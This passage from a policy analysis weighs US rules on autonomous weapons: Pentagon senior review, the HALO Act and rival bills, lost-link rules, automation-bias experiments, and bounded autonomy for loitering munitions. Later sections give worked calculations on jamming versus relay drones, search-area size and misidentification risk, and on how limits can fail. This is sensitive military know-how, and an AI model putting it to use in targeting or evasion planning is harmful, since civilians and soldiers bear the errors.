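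The company could fly prototypes in tests and exercises before the second approval, because the Pentagon doesn't count those as fielding, though it would count sending even a few prototypes to a war. If the company had finished the weapon with its own money and the Army bought it, only the second approval might apply, since the directive calls for both when the Pentagon develops a weapon and then fields it.

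The review process is hardest to manage after the munition enters service. Suppose the enemy starts setting out inflatable radars, and the company retrains the recognition software to ignore them. That changes both an algorithm and an expected countermeasure, two of the changes that can trigger a new review. If officials judge the difference substantial, the update needs both approvals again. Reviewers will have insisted that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly, but nothing in the directive makes approval of the new software equally quick.

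The company could also avoid senior review by removing the lost-link mode and selling the same airframe as a semi-autonomous weapon. The present rules therefore give developers a reason to leave target choice with a person, but also to label a weapon semi-autonomous when its software could select targets on its own.

### What nobody outside the Pentagon knows

There are no reliable public figures on how many weapons have gone through senior review, how many failed, or how long decisions took, so outsiders cannot tell whether the review has delayed anything.

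The source of any delay matters as much as its length. In an invented example, a munition spends 14 months in testing and 4 months waiting for officials. Halving the wait would save 2 of the 18 months. If the two figures were swapped, it would save 7. Wood and Hamilton suggest that testing is a large part of the problem, because the tests needed for a review can take longer than a company needs to build the next version of its software. If they are right, removing signatures would save little time unless the Pentagon also cut the tests the review requires.

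The Pentagon could settle whether the review process is too slow by publishing each year's number of requests and median time to a decision, without naming the weapons. It would be odd to rewrite the process for that reason without publishing these figures.

### The case for loosening

Trump's June memorandum blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed AI adoption, and it orders national security agencies to eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) interprets it as a shift in priority from governance to speed.

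The memorandum followed the Pentagon's own policy. In January the department said it would become an "AI-first" force "across all components, from front to back", according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

The military argument for loosening review is that weapons must adapt quickly. Ukraine and Russia constantly change their drones, software and jamming methods, and Wood and Hamilton say some of these changes take only days. They also say that recognition software works better after retraining on recent battlefield data. A weapon whose updates wait months for approval could meet an enemy that has already learned to fool it. Soldiers also die when the approval process keeps a good weapon out of use, and these deaths are easy to overlook because no investigator will report on the delay's role in them.

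The Pentagon is preparing to buy far more of these weapons. On September 30, Hegseth announced plans for a U.S. Autonomous Warfare Command, a single headquarters for the military's scattered drone programs, led by a four-star officer. The one-year effort to create it is called Project Agincourt. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the project's leaders plan to send Trump their choice of commander by January 7, 2027, and want the command to begin operating by October 1.

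The command could be created before Congress legislates for it. Vincent reports that a new combatant command needs authorization from Congress, while The National Law Review says that the president can create one under existing law and notify Congress within 60 days, as with Space Command in 2019. The two accounts may describe different things, because the budget and purchasing powers Hegseth wants could require legislation even if the command itself does not. The project's leaders wrote that if Congress doesn't act, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary."

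None of this directly changes senior review, but it would strain it. The Army alone plans to speed up work on autonomous fires, combat vehicles and other systems for fielding by fiscal 2028. If even a few of these systems select their own targets, the same small group of officials will have to review them. The directive would also need to include the new command. It now makes the military departments, Special Operations Command and defense agencies responsible for submitting weapons for approval.

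### What a looser review could look like

Hegseth has already sped up approvals for systems that shoot down or disable drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes several changes in his September 28 memo that the Pentagon could copy. Lawyers should finish weapon reviews within 10 days of receiving the information they need. A service cannot repeat another's safety review unless something material has changed. Officials can grant interim or time-limited approval when testing indicates low or manageable risk, and commanders are to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the system. If an official doesn't answer a request within 30 days, the requester must tell the secretary's office.

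These changes would affect the imagined munition in quite different ways. A deadline for an answer would do little more than remove idle time. Reciprocity would help if the Marine Corps wanted the same munition for the same mission. Interim approval would change more, because the Army could use the weapon in combat, where a recognition error can kill people, before its tests were complete.

The Pentagon could also delegate approval to a lower level, such as the secretary of the Army or the new command. That would probably be the fastest option. But officials whose success depends on fielding drones quickly would then decide whether a drone is ready, and the under secretaries and the vice chairman, who see weapons from every service, would no longer compare them.

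Wood and Hamilton propose saving time without removing checks by placing legal and operational advisers inside defense companies during development, where they would give advice when a company asks for it. Problems would then come up while they are cheap to fix, and much of the evidence for the final review would already exist. One weakness is that a company can ignore the adviser. The proposal also requires enough qualified advisers.

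Some proposals would extend the rules. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that combines sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system. If the Pentagon adopted that definition and kept the present review, more systems could need approval. Just Security favors updating the definitions over an overhaul.

### Objections and replies

A week after Trump signed the memorandum, Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth that a rapid update could endanger American troops, allies and partners. Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risk if it fielded weapons faster, compressed testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported that the 90-day timetable was one of his concerns.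 The Pentagon has since missed the deadline, which suggests that it did not rush the text.

The memorandum also calls for rigorous testing and holds commanders accountable for legal obligations. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees it as part of a more cautious turn in Trump's AI policy. That is a fair description of the memorandum as a whole, but the memorandum is weaker evidence of caution about autonomous weapons. Its testing requirement is general, and its order to update the directive leaves the contents to Hegseth, who has repeatedly dismissed earlier caution about AI.

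The most concrete evidence for the critics comes from the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress. In October it reported on a survey of 10 officials, each helping to build a different one of the more than 300 military AI projects under way. According to KJZZ, six said their teams had identified risks in using the project in operations, four said their requirements did not align with the Pentagon's responsible AI principles, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor their project continuously after deployment. The office that teaches those principles had filled three of its 10 positions by February, and the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest.

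These figures need careful handling because ten projects are too few to represent 300, some were at an early stage, and they included surveillance and planning tools that would never need senior review. A team that has identified risks may also be more careful than one that hasn't. The answers about monitoring are harder to discount, because monitoring is among the things officials must verify before fielding an autonomous weapon. If the staff who run a project don't know whether monitoring will happen, a senior official two levels up may be approving a plan that won't be carried out.

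Human Rights Watch (2023) found that the current text had shortcomings similar to those of the 2012 version. Supporters of the 2023 rewrite told Breaking Defense that its flowchart and working group made the process clearer without imposing major new limits. The two camps want opposite things but roughly agree that the rewrite did not restrict much, which is an argument against being satisfied with the present review.

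The present review does not require perfection, though supporters of a looser one sometimes argue as if it did. Under the directive, minimizing failures means reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission, and officials are not expected to do this by forgoing all attacks. The disagreement is over who decides what is acceptable and how much evidence they need first.

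### The defense bill in Congress

Congress could take part of this choice away from the Pentagon. The House Armed Services Committee approved its version of the annual defense authorization bill for fiscal 2027 on June 4, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). The Senate committee approved its own version that month, but no joint text has been publicly reported yet.

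Tim Kaine, a Democrat on the Senate committee, expects the authorization bill and the defense spending legislation to "get resolved at the same time", according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. Congress must pass a spending measure by December 11 to avoid a government shutdown. If the authorization bill is unfinished when the new Congress convenes on January 3, 2027, it expires and lawmakers must start again. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) puts Jack Reed in line to chair the Senate committee under the new Democratic majority. Reed sponsors the Coons-Reed bill, so a fresh start might well produce stricter rules.

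The clearest known difference between the House and Senate texts is that only the Senate committee's bill provides for the new command. Section 917 would authorize a U.S. Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command with its own budget line, career fields and authority over operational testing. The command would resemble the one in Hegseth's plan but have less power over purchasing. It is less clear how far House negotiators would accept the Senate's rules on autonomous weapons.

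If Congress wrote the human-judgment standard and the existing review into law, Hegseth could speed up the review with deadlines or more staff, but he could not abolish it by rewriting the directive. Whether he could delegate approval or widen the exemptions would depend on the law's final wording. He would have little room to do either if the law named the approving officials and listed the exemptions, but a great deal if it only required "a review." The waiver's wording matters too, because an unlimited waiver could undo the law's other limits.

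### The evidence on each criterion

Loosening the review would affect how soon a weapon gets new software after the enemy changes its jamming or decoys, not how many **missions it completes under jamming** on the day it enters service. The present rules already allow weapons that select their own targets after losing contact, as long as officials approve them. The pace of change in Ukraine makes an effect on updates plausible, but nobody has published a trial that measures it.

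There is no public rate of **unintended engagements** for weapons that passed senior review or for comparable weapons that skipped it. The case for the review is that its requirements, such as realistic testing and monitoring, ought to catch some errors before they kill anyone. A deadline for review decisions would probably do little harm. Interim approval before testing ends is riskier, especially because Hegseth cut the staff of the office that oversees operational testing.

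The review helps **accountability** by requiring designs that investigators can audit and by leaving a record of who judged the weapon ready. The review doesn't record who launched a particular munition or what that person knew, so it can't ensure accountability by itself. The survey answers about monitoring also raise doubts about how fully teams carry out the requirements. Delegation would still put a named official on record, but that official would be closer to the people who want the weapon.

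The strongest argument for loosening the review process is that it could shorten **time to field**, but the size of the gain is unknown. The 10-day and 30-day limits in the counter-drone memo are targets, and there are no published results to compare with them. Loosening would probably speed up updates to weapons already in service more than new designs, which need long testing anyway.

The direct cost of the review is almost certainly small, since it is mainly the time of officials, lawyers and a working group. By comparison, the Pentagon has asked for $53.6 billion for its Drone Dominance initiative in fiscal 2027, according to Legal 500. Faults that reviewers find late cost more, because engineers have already built newer versions on top of the flawed one. Starting the review earlier would reduce that cost. Skipping it would leave soldiers to discover the same faults, and the Pentagon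 would then have to pay to repair every munition already in the field.

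## Requiring a person to choose every target

Officials currently review whether a weapon that selects its own targets is safe enough to field. Requiring a person to choose every target would make this review unnecessary, because no such weapon would be allowed. Supporters of several bills introduced in Congress in mid-2026 say the bills would keep humans in charge, but most would not go as far as requiring a person to choose every target.

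The AI Guardrails Act, by Senator Elissa Slotkin of Michigan, would ensure that humans authorize "when and how" lethal autonomous weapons fire, according to her office. A commander who sends a radar-hunting drone into a chosen area arguably meets that standard without knowing which radar it will hit. A bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand of New York would let AI support human judgment in high-consequence decisions but not replace it, according to Small Wars Journal's *Gillibrand Bill Puts a Human in the Loop* (2026).

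Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, leads a bipartisan House bill that would exempt missile defenses. He said no machine should have "the power to decide to kill a human being on its own," according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). But the stated purpose of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026* (2026) is "appropriate levels of human command responsibility," which is nearly as open to interpretation as the Pentagon's standard.

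### The HALO Act

Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, introduced a more specific bill on June 8, 2026, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), known as the HALO Act (S. 4697). The Senate Armed Services Committee based its draft defense bill on the Coons-Reed bill instead, so Schiff would probably have to reintroduce the HALO Act when the new Congress convenes in January.

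The act covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that use AI to generate, prioritize, recommend or engage targets. Much of the text copies Directive 3000.09, including the list of officials who approve a weapon and most of the exemptions, so the differences in wording matter most.

The first is the **designated commander**. For each engagement or class of engagements, the secretary of defense would have to identify an officer who is legally accountable, however much AI contributed to choosing the target, and who must exercise "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control" over the use of force. But the act defines the designated commander as the highest-ranking commissioned officer in the chain of command with operational or administrative authority over the weapon. Read literally, that could mean a four-star general far from the battlefield, who can be held accountable for a whole class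 of strikes but cannot judge each one. Designating the officer who authorized the launch instead would fix this.

The HALO Act also sets **limits on time, area and targets**. The 2023 directive already limits time and area. Scharre (2023), who led the working group that drafted the 2012 version, concludes in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* that the Pentagon therefore cannot field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography. The act adds a designated set of potential targets. If a weapon cannot finish within its limits, the act requires it to break off until both an operator and a commander have evaluated the situation, while the directive requires only an operator's input.

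None of these clauses requires a person to choose each target. Even while its link works, a weapon that has passed senior review could pick a tank from the designated set on its own.

The requirement appears only in the act's lost-link rule. When communications degrade or fail, an uncrewed weapon may select and engage only targets that an authorized operator has already selected. This would rule out the hypothetical munition with the 5 km search box. The rule would also apply when the link is poor but not lost, because it covers "degraded" communications, a term the act does not define.

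The rule covers individual targets, specific target groups, and "general classes or specific types of targets." The last phrase was probably meant to stop a weapon from hunting every tank of one model. But a lawyer could argue that an operator who picks a model of tank before launch has selected a type, so the weapon may attack any such tank it finds. The stronger reading is that each tank is still an individual target that nobody selected. A sentence saying that choosing a class does not count as choosing its members would resolve the ambiguity. The act should also address weapons built without a radio, since they never have a communications link that could be lost.

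The act keeps the directive's exclusions, such as mines and wire-guided munitions. It also exempts two kinds of system when there is too little time for a person to approve each intercept and no death or serious injury is reasonably foreseeable: systems used only against incoming munitions, and "unmanned aircraft systems." The drafters probably meant defenses against drones, but as printed the clause exempts the drones themselves. The casualty condition limits the effect of this wording, because most trucks and radars that a drone might attack have people in or near them.

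The HALO Act also changes which weapons need senior review. The directive exempts a semi-autonomous weapon if the Pentagon does not intend it to select targets in any mode, while the act exempts one only if it cannot do so. A drone like the Altius might therefore need review even if its operators always make the final decision.

The act would take effect 180 days after enactment. The secretary would then have another 180 days to check covered weapons already in use, and would have to immediately stop using any that did not demonstrably comply. Yet the same paragraph of the act lets the secretary submit a justification for "continued use" while engineers fix the weapon, which is hard to reconcile with that requirement.

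### The lost-link rule the Pentagon dropped

The HALO Act revives a rule from the Department of Defense's 2012 directive, which required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to be designed so that, if communications were degraded or lost, they would engage only targets an operator had already selected. The 2023 directive has no such sentence.

The 2012 rule was only a condition for skipping senior review, so the Pentagon did not lift a ban when it revised the text in 2023. Under the 2012 rule, a company that wanted its drone to choose targets after losing contact could ask top officials to approve it. The 2023 text has much the same effect, because a drone designed to do this normally requires senior review.

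The old rule was easier to test, though, because an evaluator could switch off the radio and watch what the drone did. The 2023 exemption depends on how the Pentagon intends to use the weapon, which is harder to check. The Department of Defense now lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure that engineers have to guard against. Scharre's commentary on the 2023 text covers only the changes he considered most significant and does not mention the deleted sentence.

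### "Ultimate human responsibility"

Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat and former Navy combat pilot, introduced a looser bill in the U.S. Senate four days before Schiff did. The *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (S. 4682) defines ultimate human responsibility as the ability of a commander or operator to understand the context in which the weapon operates; to supervise, intervene in or terminate its use of force; and to ensure that it complies with the law. The definition does not require the commander or operator to choose any targets.

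Kelly's bill would also require fail-safes that give operators manual control when an enemy jams or spoofs the weapon. But the requirement applies only "to the maximum extent practicable" and "when appropriate given system design." If a company designed a munition to work without a link, the Pentagon could argue that manual control was not appropriate. No operator can take manual control if a jammer has cut the drone's only radio link, so the requirement matters mainly for weapons with a second channel. Other parts of the bill, on certification and incident reports, would strengthen testing.

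| Text | Weapons covered | What happens when the link fails |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Defense, 2012 | Semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms | No new targets, unless senior officials approve the weapon |
| Department of Defense, 2023 | No separate lost-link rule | A weapon designed to select new targets needs senior approval |
| HALO Act | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms | No new targets, outside the listed exemptions |
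| Kelly's bill | Autonomous weapons and military AI | Manual control where practicable and appropriate to the design |

Kelly's phrase has advanced further in Congress than Schiff's rule. The Arms Control Association reported that the Senate committee's draft would require designs that let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility." Small Wars Journal (2026) describes Kelly's provision as codifying the 2023 policy, which suggests it would not forbid anything the Pentagon can now approve. The House committee's shorter version would leave more to the Pentagon by telling it to update its own directive.

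### Keeping a person in control despite jamming

A lost-link rule has no drawback if the operator can still reach the weapon or has already chosen the target. There are three main ways to meet either condition.

Fiber-optic cable limits a drone's range to a little over 30 km. The spool also adds weight that could go to explosives or batteries, and the cable can snag or break. Each hand-flown drone needs its own pilot for the whole flight, so a unit cannot fly more at once than it has trained pilots.

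**Relay drones** reduce the effect of jamming but use aircraft that could otherwise attack. In the earlier jamming example, a drone 10 km from its operator and 1 km from a jammer of equal power received a jamming signal 100 times stronger than the operator's. If a relay with a transmitter as strong as the operator's flies on the same line, 2 km behind the attacking drone, the jamming at that drone is only (2/1)², or 4, times stronger than the relay's signal. The relay is 8 km from the operator and 3 km from the jammer, so the jamming it receives is (8/3)², or about 7, times stronger than the operator's signal. The worst ratio along the link therefore falls from 100 to about 7, which a good frequency-hopping radio might tolerate. But an enemy who shoots down the relay may cut off every drone that depends on it.

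**Choosing the target before the link drops** reduces flexibility. It works well against stationary targets, such as the aircraft on Russian airfields in Operation Spiderweb, but moving targets are harder. A drone flying 80 km at 120 km/h takes 40 minutes, by which time a truck convoy moving at 30 km/h could be 20 km away. If the operator can confirm the target by video when the drone has 4 km left to fly, the trucks can move only 1 km before it arrives, and the drone's camera can probably follow them. The rule therefore restricts the drone's use much less if the link lasts until the drone is near its target.

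Like the directive, the HALO Act does not settle whether a swarm may pursue a tank formation that has scattered, but it requires a commander's review before a weapon attacks "previously unauthorized" targets. A commander cannot conduct that review over a jammed link, so a cautious unit would program the swarm to end the pursuit.

The rule hampers American forces most when the target is mobile, more than about 30 km away, and protected by jamming strong enough to defeat relays. Staff evaluating the rule would need to estimate how often those forces would face all three conditions at once.

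### How often people catch a machine's mistakes

One argument for human choice is that a person will notice when the weapon is about to hit the wrong thing. Psychologists have tested similar situations for decades, and their results cast some doubt on this. People can show automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output over other evidence. They may follow bad advice or miss a problem because the computer did not flag it.

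Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, tested 80 students on a simulated flying task. All the students monitored gauges that were always right, and some also had an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to flag an event, the students using it responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without it. When the gauges contradicted the aid's advice, students followed the advice about 65 percent of the time.

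*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024) tested a decision closer to military targeting. More than 500 participants were quickly shown a series of aerial images marked as enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to say whether it showed an enemy or a civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random, and they could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. Their first answers were right about 70 percent of the time, but their final answers were right only about half the time. When the robot disagreed, most people changed their minds.

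Neither experiment used trained soldiers choosing real targets, and no army would knowingly field software that gave random advice. The experiments measure how people respond when a machine is wrong, not how often it is wrong. But if software proposed 20 wrong targets in every 1,000, and operators accepted bad advice as often as Skitka's students did, they would approve 13 of the 20.

Experience with AI seems to help people judge its advice, but the improvement isn't steady. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a human analyst or an AI. People who knew least about AI were slightly reluctant to trust it. People who knew a little more tended to rely on it too much, and the effect leveled off among the most knowledgeable. If soldiers behave the same way, a short course in AI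 could make some of them worse at catching its errors.

Operators are more likely to catch a mistake if they have time to think, information that doesn't come from the software recommending the target, and real freedom to say no. The HALO Act mentions part of this, but states only that tests "may" check whether operators have enough time and can reject recommendations. The Act should say "shall," because without such tests nobody would know whether the operator's approval was preventing errors.

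### Two failures with people in charge

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defense batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On March 23 one battery destroyed a British Tornado, killing both crew members, and on April 2 another shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot. The Patriot is the kind of supervised system that the directive now exempts from senior review.

A British inquiry into the Tornado's loss found that the Patriot had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radars. The crew had the authority to hold fire but accepted the classification. Some of their battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they lacked a full picture of the friendly aircraft around them.

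The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software. The board recommended more operator involvement and control. It also noted that coalition aircraft had flown 41,000 sorties near about 60 batteries, which gave the system millions of chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft. With that many chances, even a very rare error was likely to happen.

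In the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on February 28, 2026, Palantir's Maven system, which uses AI to help staffs find and prioritize targets, helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released official findings by November 26.

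Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven was reportedly running Anthropic's AI model Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said a human makes the final decision in such strikes, but he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in this one.

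If the press accounts are right, requiring a person to choose every target would not have prevented the strike on the school, because people approved it. The pace of targeting may have mattered more. A thousand targets in a day is about one every 86 seconds across the whole force, but many staffs worked at once, so that average does not show how long anyone spent on the school. The Pentagon's findings could show this, if it publishes them.

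### A veteran's case for human judgment

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) argues for human judgment by describing his own mistake. In August 2009, he led an Army Ranger platoon in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, and both his snipers and his machine-gun team reported movement. Ramos authorized them to fire. They hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

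Ramos thinks AI that combined sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome that day, and he does not claim that a human would have done better than a machine. But he objects to letting the machine decide. On a war-torn street, a child crouching by the road might be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. Ramos argues that soldiers work out which by reading intent and context, while AI only compares patterns with its training data. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work in less cluttered places, such as the open ocean and the sky.

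His argument is strongest on responsibility. Ramos immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it. Investigators could ask what he knew and why he acted on it, and the Army could train the next platoon leader differently.

The argument is weaker on error rates. He made his own mistake despite having good information, experienced soldiers and several sources that agreed. His claim that AI "structurally cannot" replace human judgment in close combat is a prediction about all future software, which one firefight cannot support. The Patriot cases also complicate his exception for the sky, because the airspace over Iraq was crowded with friendly aircraft that the system could mistake for threats.

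His example of the child matters less for a weapon searching for radars or tanks 80 km away than for one aimed at people, but it still matters because those vehicles may drive through towns.

### A limit set by a supplier

AI companies can also require human control through their contracts. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon barred the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. Axios reported that tensions over these limits grew after the Pentagon used AI in the raid that captured Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro. In February the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to drop both limits, in line with Hegseth's order that suppliers accept "any lawful use."

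Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26. He argued that current AI models were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, though he accepted that such weapons might one day be important for defense. He also offered to work with the Pentagon to make the models more reliable.

The Pentagon argued that the law and its own policies should decide how it uses a tool, and that a supplier should not be able to veto military operations. Officials said they had no interest in the uses Anthropic had ruled out. After the company refused to lift its restrictions, the Pentagon declared it a supply-chain risk, one of the steps the Arms Control Association calls "unprecedented coercive actions."

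The Pentagon is right that a contract is a poor place to settle national policy. A company can change its terms at will, voters cannot remove its executives, and a competitor can agree to what it refuses. Software that recognizes a tank from a drone's camera does not have to come from a large AI laboratory. Amodei's uncertainty about Minab also shows that a supplier may not know how the military is using its model. But Anthropic's warning about reliability deserves attention, because a developer often knows better than its customers where its models fail. The Pentagon could require suppliers to share that evidence with reviewers without giving them control over its operations.

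### The evidence on the five criteria

Under jamming, the rule may prevent few missions from being completed if an operator can approve the target during a brief contact, but many if the link fails permanently first. No public trial has measured the difference. The criterion also excludes attacks on bridges, parked aircraft and other targets that someone selected before launch, which the rule does not affect. A staff should report those attacks separately, or the rule will seem to prevent a larger share of missions than it would in a campaign with many fixed targets.

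The rule would prevent unintended engagements in which a weapon chooses the wrong target after losing contact. People could still choose the wrong target or approve a machine's bad suggestion. The experiments and the Patriot cases give good reason to expect some of those errors, but there is no public comparison of error rates for human-approved and autonomous drone strikes. The rule also needs a safe plan for drones that abort an attack because of jamming, since they will come down still carrying explosives.

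The strongest argument for the rule is accountability. An operator's choice leaves a record at the control station that survives after the munition is destroyed. The HALO Act would require records of both the operator's actions and the weapon's decision logic. Its definition of the designated commander could weaken accountability, because the officer who meets it might have known nothing about the strike.

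How quickly weapons can be fielded depends on how Congress or the Pentagon writes the rule. Semi-autonomous weapons are already in service, so a simple lost-link rule would probably add little delay beyond testing. The HALO Act could cause longer delays because more weapons would need review under its capability test. It could also force units to stop using some weapons within a year of enactment.

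Destroying a target costs more when more drones fail to attack. At the completion rates in the earlier invented example, destroying 10 targets with the link cut would take 100 drones under the rule and 20 with bounded autonomy. At an invented price of $100,000 per drone, that is $10 million compared with $2 million, not counting relays and pilots. The gap would be much smaller if the link were cut only some of the time, and the rule would save some money on testing weapons that select their own targets.

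## Allowing limited autonomy when communications are cut

Under a lost-link rule, a drone that loses contact before anyone has selected a target must give up its attack. Bounded autonomy would let it continue within limits that a commander sets before launch. Directive 3000.09 already requires limits on time and area, but it gives no figures and does not cap the number of attacks. Under bounded autonomy, someone would have to write the limits down for each mission. For the imagined munition with a range of 80 km, an order might read:

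> If the link fails before an operator selects a target, the munition may search the 5 km by 5 km square on the attached map for up to 20 minutes after it arrives. It may attack one military radar or one armored vehicle, but only if it can fix its position to within 500 m, detects no people on foot within 100 m of the target, and has received no recall. The battalion commander, whose name appears below, approved these limits at 14:10.

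### How each limit can fail

The area limit works only if the munition can locate itself accurately, and jamming usually disrupts satellite navigation before it cuts the link. One safeguard is to shrink the search area as the munition's position becomes less certain. A munition that could be 1 km off in any direction would search only the inner 3 km by 3 km, about a third of the approved area, so it would stay within the approved area despite the error. This fails against spoofing, because false signals give the munition a wrong position without increasing its estimated error.

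Long solo flights add to the problem. An expert interviewed for UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* describes an operator guiding the drone to the target's area, where it then searches alone. He warns that on a solo flight of 200 km, a system error could make the drone a threat to civilians or friendly forces. An order could therefore also limit how far the munition flies without contact before it starts to search.

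A time limit is easier to enforce because jamming cannot stop an onboard clock. It would be better to start the clock when the area was last observed than when the weapon arrives. If the staff last saw the area 10 minutes before launch, and the weapon then flies for 40 minutes and searches for 20, an attack at the end of the search would rely on information 70 minutes old.

Limiting attacks to equipment protects people on foot, but not the crews inside the vehicles. The limit also depends on what the software can recognize. According to Bondar's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (2026), the V2U, a Russian loitering munition, reportedly picks out vehicles, infrastructure and human activity by contrast, shape and motion, without identifying what they are. Better software can tell a tank from a tractor, but Russia and Ukraine both use the T-72, and a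 camera may not show whose tank it is or whether the crew is trying to surrender. Radars are easier to identify because they transmit a recognizable signal.

A cap on the number of attacks has little effect on a single munition that destroys itself on impact, but it matters for groups. Forty munitions with the same software, each limited to one attack, can make the same mistake 40 times, and jamming may prevent them from reporting to one another what they have hit. Giving each munition its own square would stop several from hitting the same object, but only launching fewer munitions would limit the total damage from a shared fault.

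Abort conditions usually rely on the same camera that might misidentify the target. The enemy can also trigger an abort on purpose, for example by standing mannequins beside a radar. The wording of the order matters too, because "do not attack if you see people" permits an attack when fog hides them, while "attack only if you can see that nobody is there" does not.

The value of the last limit, approval by a named commander, depends on how well that commander knows the area. A general who approves a hundred map squares a day, most of them proposed by software, cannot vouch for each one as a battalion commander could after watching it by drone that morning. The Pentagon could cap how many such orders one officer may have open at a time.

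### How search area affects the risk

A simple formula shows why the size of the square matters so much:

expected wrongful engagements = D × A × p

D is the number of civilian lookalikes per square kilometer, such as tractors or construction machines that resemble armored vehicles from the air. A is the area searched in square kilometers, and p is the chance that the software mistakes any one lookalike for a target.

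Suppose, for illustration, that there are 0.2 lookalikes per square kilometer and the software misclassifies 2 percent of them. The expected number of wrongful engagements in a search of a 5 km by 5 km square is then 0.2 × 25 × 0.02 = 0.1, or an average of one every 10 searches. For a 2 km by 2 km square, it is 0.2 × 4 × 0.02 = 0.016, or about one every 60 searches.

The smaller square is safer, but the target is more likely to have left it. A tank that starts from the center and drives straight toward the nearest edge at 20 km/h leaves the 5 km square in 7.5 minutes and the 2 km square in 3. To be sure of covering the tank, the staff must make the square larger for every minute that passes after the last sighting:

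| Age of the sighting | Side of the square | Area | Expected wrongful engagements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 2 km | 4 sq km | 0.016 |
| 7.5 minutes | 5 km | 25 sq km | 0.1 |
| 20 minutes | 13.3 km | 178 sq km | 0.71 |

The side of the square grows in proportion to the delay, so the area and the expected errors grow with the delay squared. Halving the age of the information cuts the expected errors by three quarters. Engineers would have to reduce the software's error rate from 2 percent to 0.5 percent to get the same improvement from the software alone. A scout drone that reports a few minutes before the link fails may therefore improve safety more than a better recognition model.

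The formula leaves out several factors that can raise the risk. Lookalikes cluster on farms and in villages, where tanks also hide, so an average density for open country understates how many a munition would encounter in the places it would search most carefully. If the software judges each object afresh on every pass, five passes could raise a 2 percent chance of error to almost 10 percent. Decoys, fog and dense towns all make recognition harder, so an error rate measured on a clear day at a test range may not hold in combat. The testing option covers how to measure that rate properly.

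The formula overstates the risk in other respects. A one-way munition can make only one wrongful attack, and it stops searching once it finds a real tank. In the 20-minute case, the chance that it would misjudge at least one lookalike across the whole square is about half, not 71 percent. The formula also counts all errors equally, whether the munition hits an empty tractor or a full fuel truck, and it leaves out bystanders killed in an attack on a real target.

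### A tank formation that scatters

The directive is unclear about whether an operator's selection of a formation still holds after the formation scatters, and this matters most when nobody can reach the drones. Suppose an operator selects six tanks parked in a field and launches a swarm on a 20-minute flight. The link fails on the way, and by the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have dispersed into woods and nearby villages. The swarm is completing an attack that a person ordered if the original selection still holds, but is choosing its own targets if the selection has lapsed.

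The argument that the operator's original judgment still holds is fairly strong on its face, because the operator chose those particular tanks and moving into the trees does not make them civilian objects. But the operator also judged the surroundings. Attacking a tank in an empty field can be lawful even if attacking the same tank beside an occupied house would not be, because the expected civilian harm is greater near the house.

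The swarm also has to distinguish the selected tanks from others. If it would attack a seventh tank that was never in the field but drove through the search area, it is selecting by type, which the directive's definition of a specific target group does not cover. The selection would remain valid if a scout had tracked each of the six tanks and passed their positions to the swarm before the link failed, or if all six had moved a short distance together. Otherwise it should lapse.

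Just Security also notes that if the swarm goes on to attack unlawfully, it is unclear whether or how the commander who approved the original target would be responsible. A commander could remove most of that doubt by signing a second order before launch that states what the swarm may do if the formation has scattered. A swarm designed to follow such an order can select targets, so it would need senior review.

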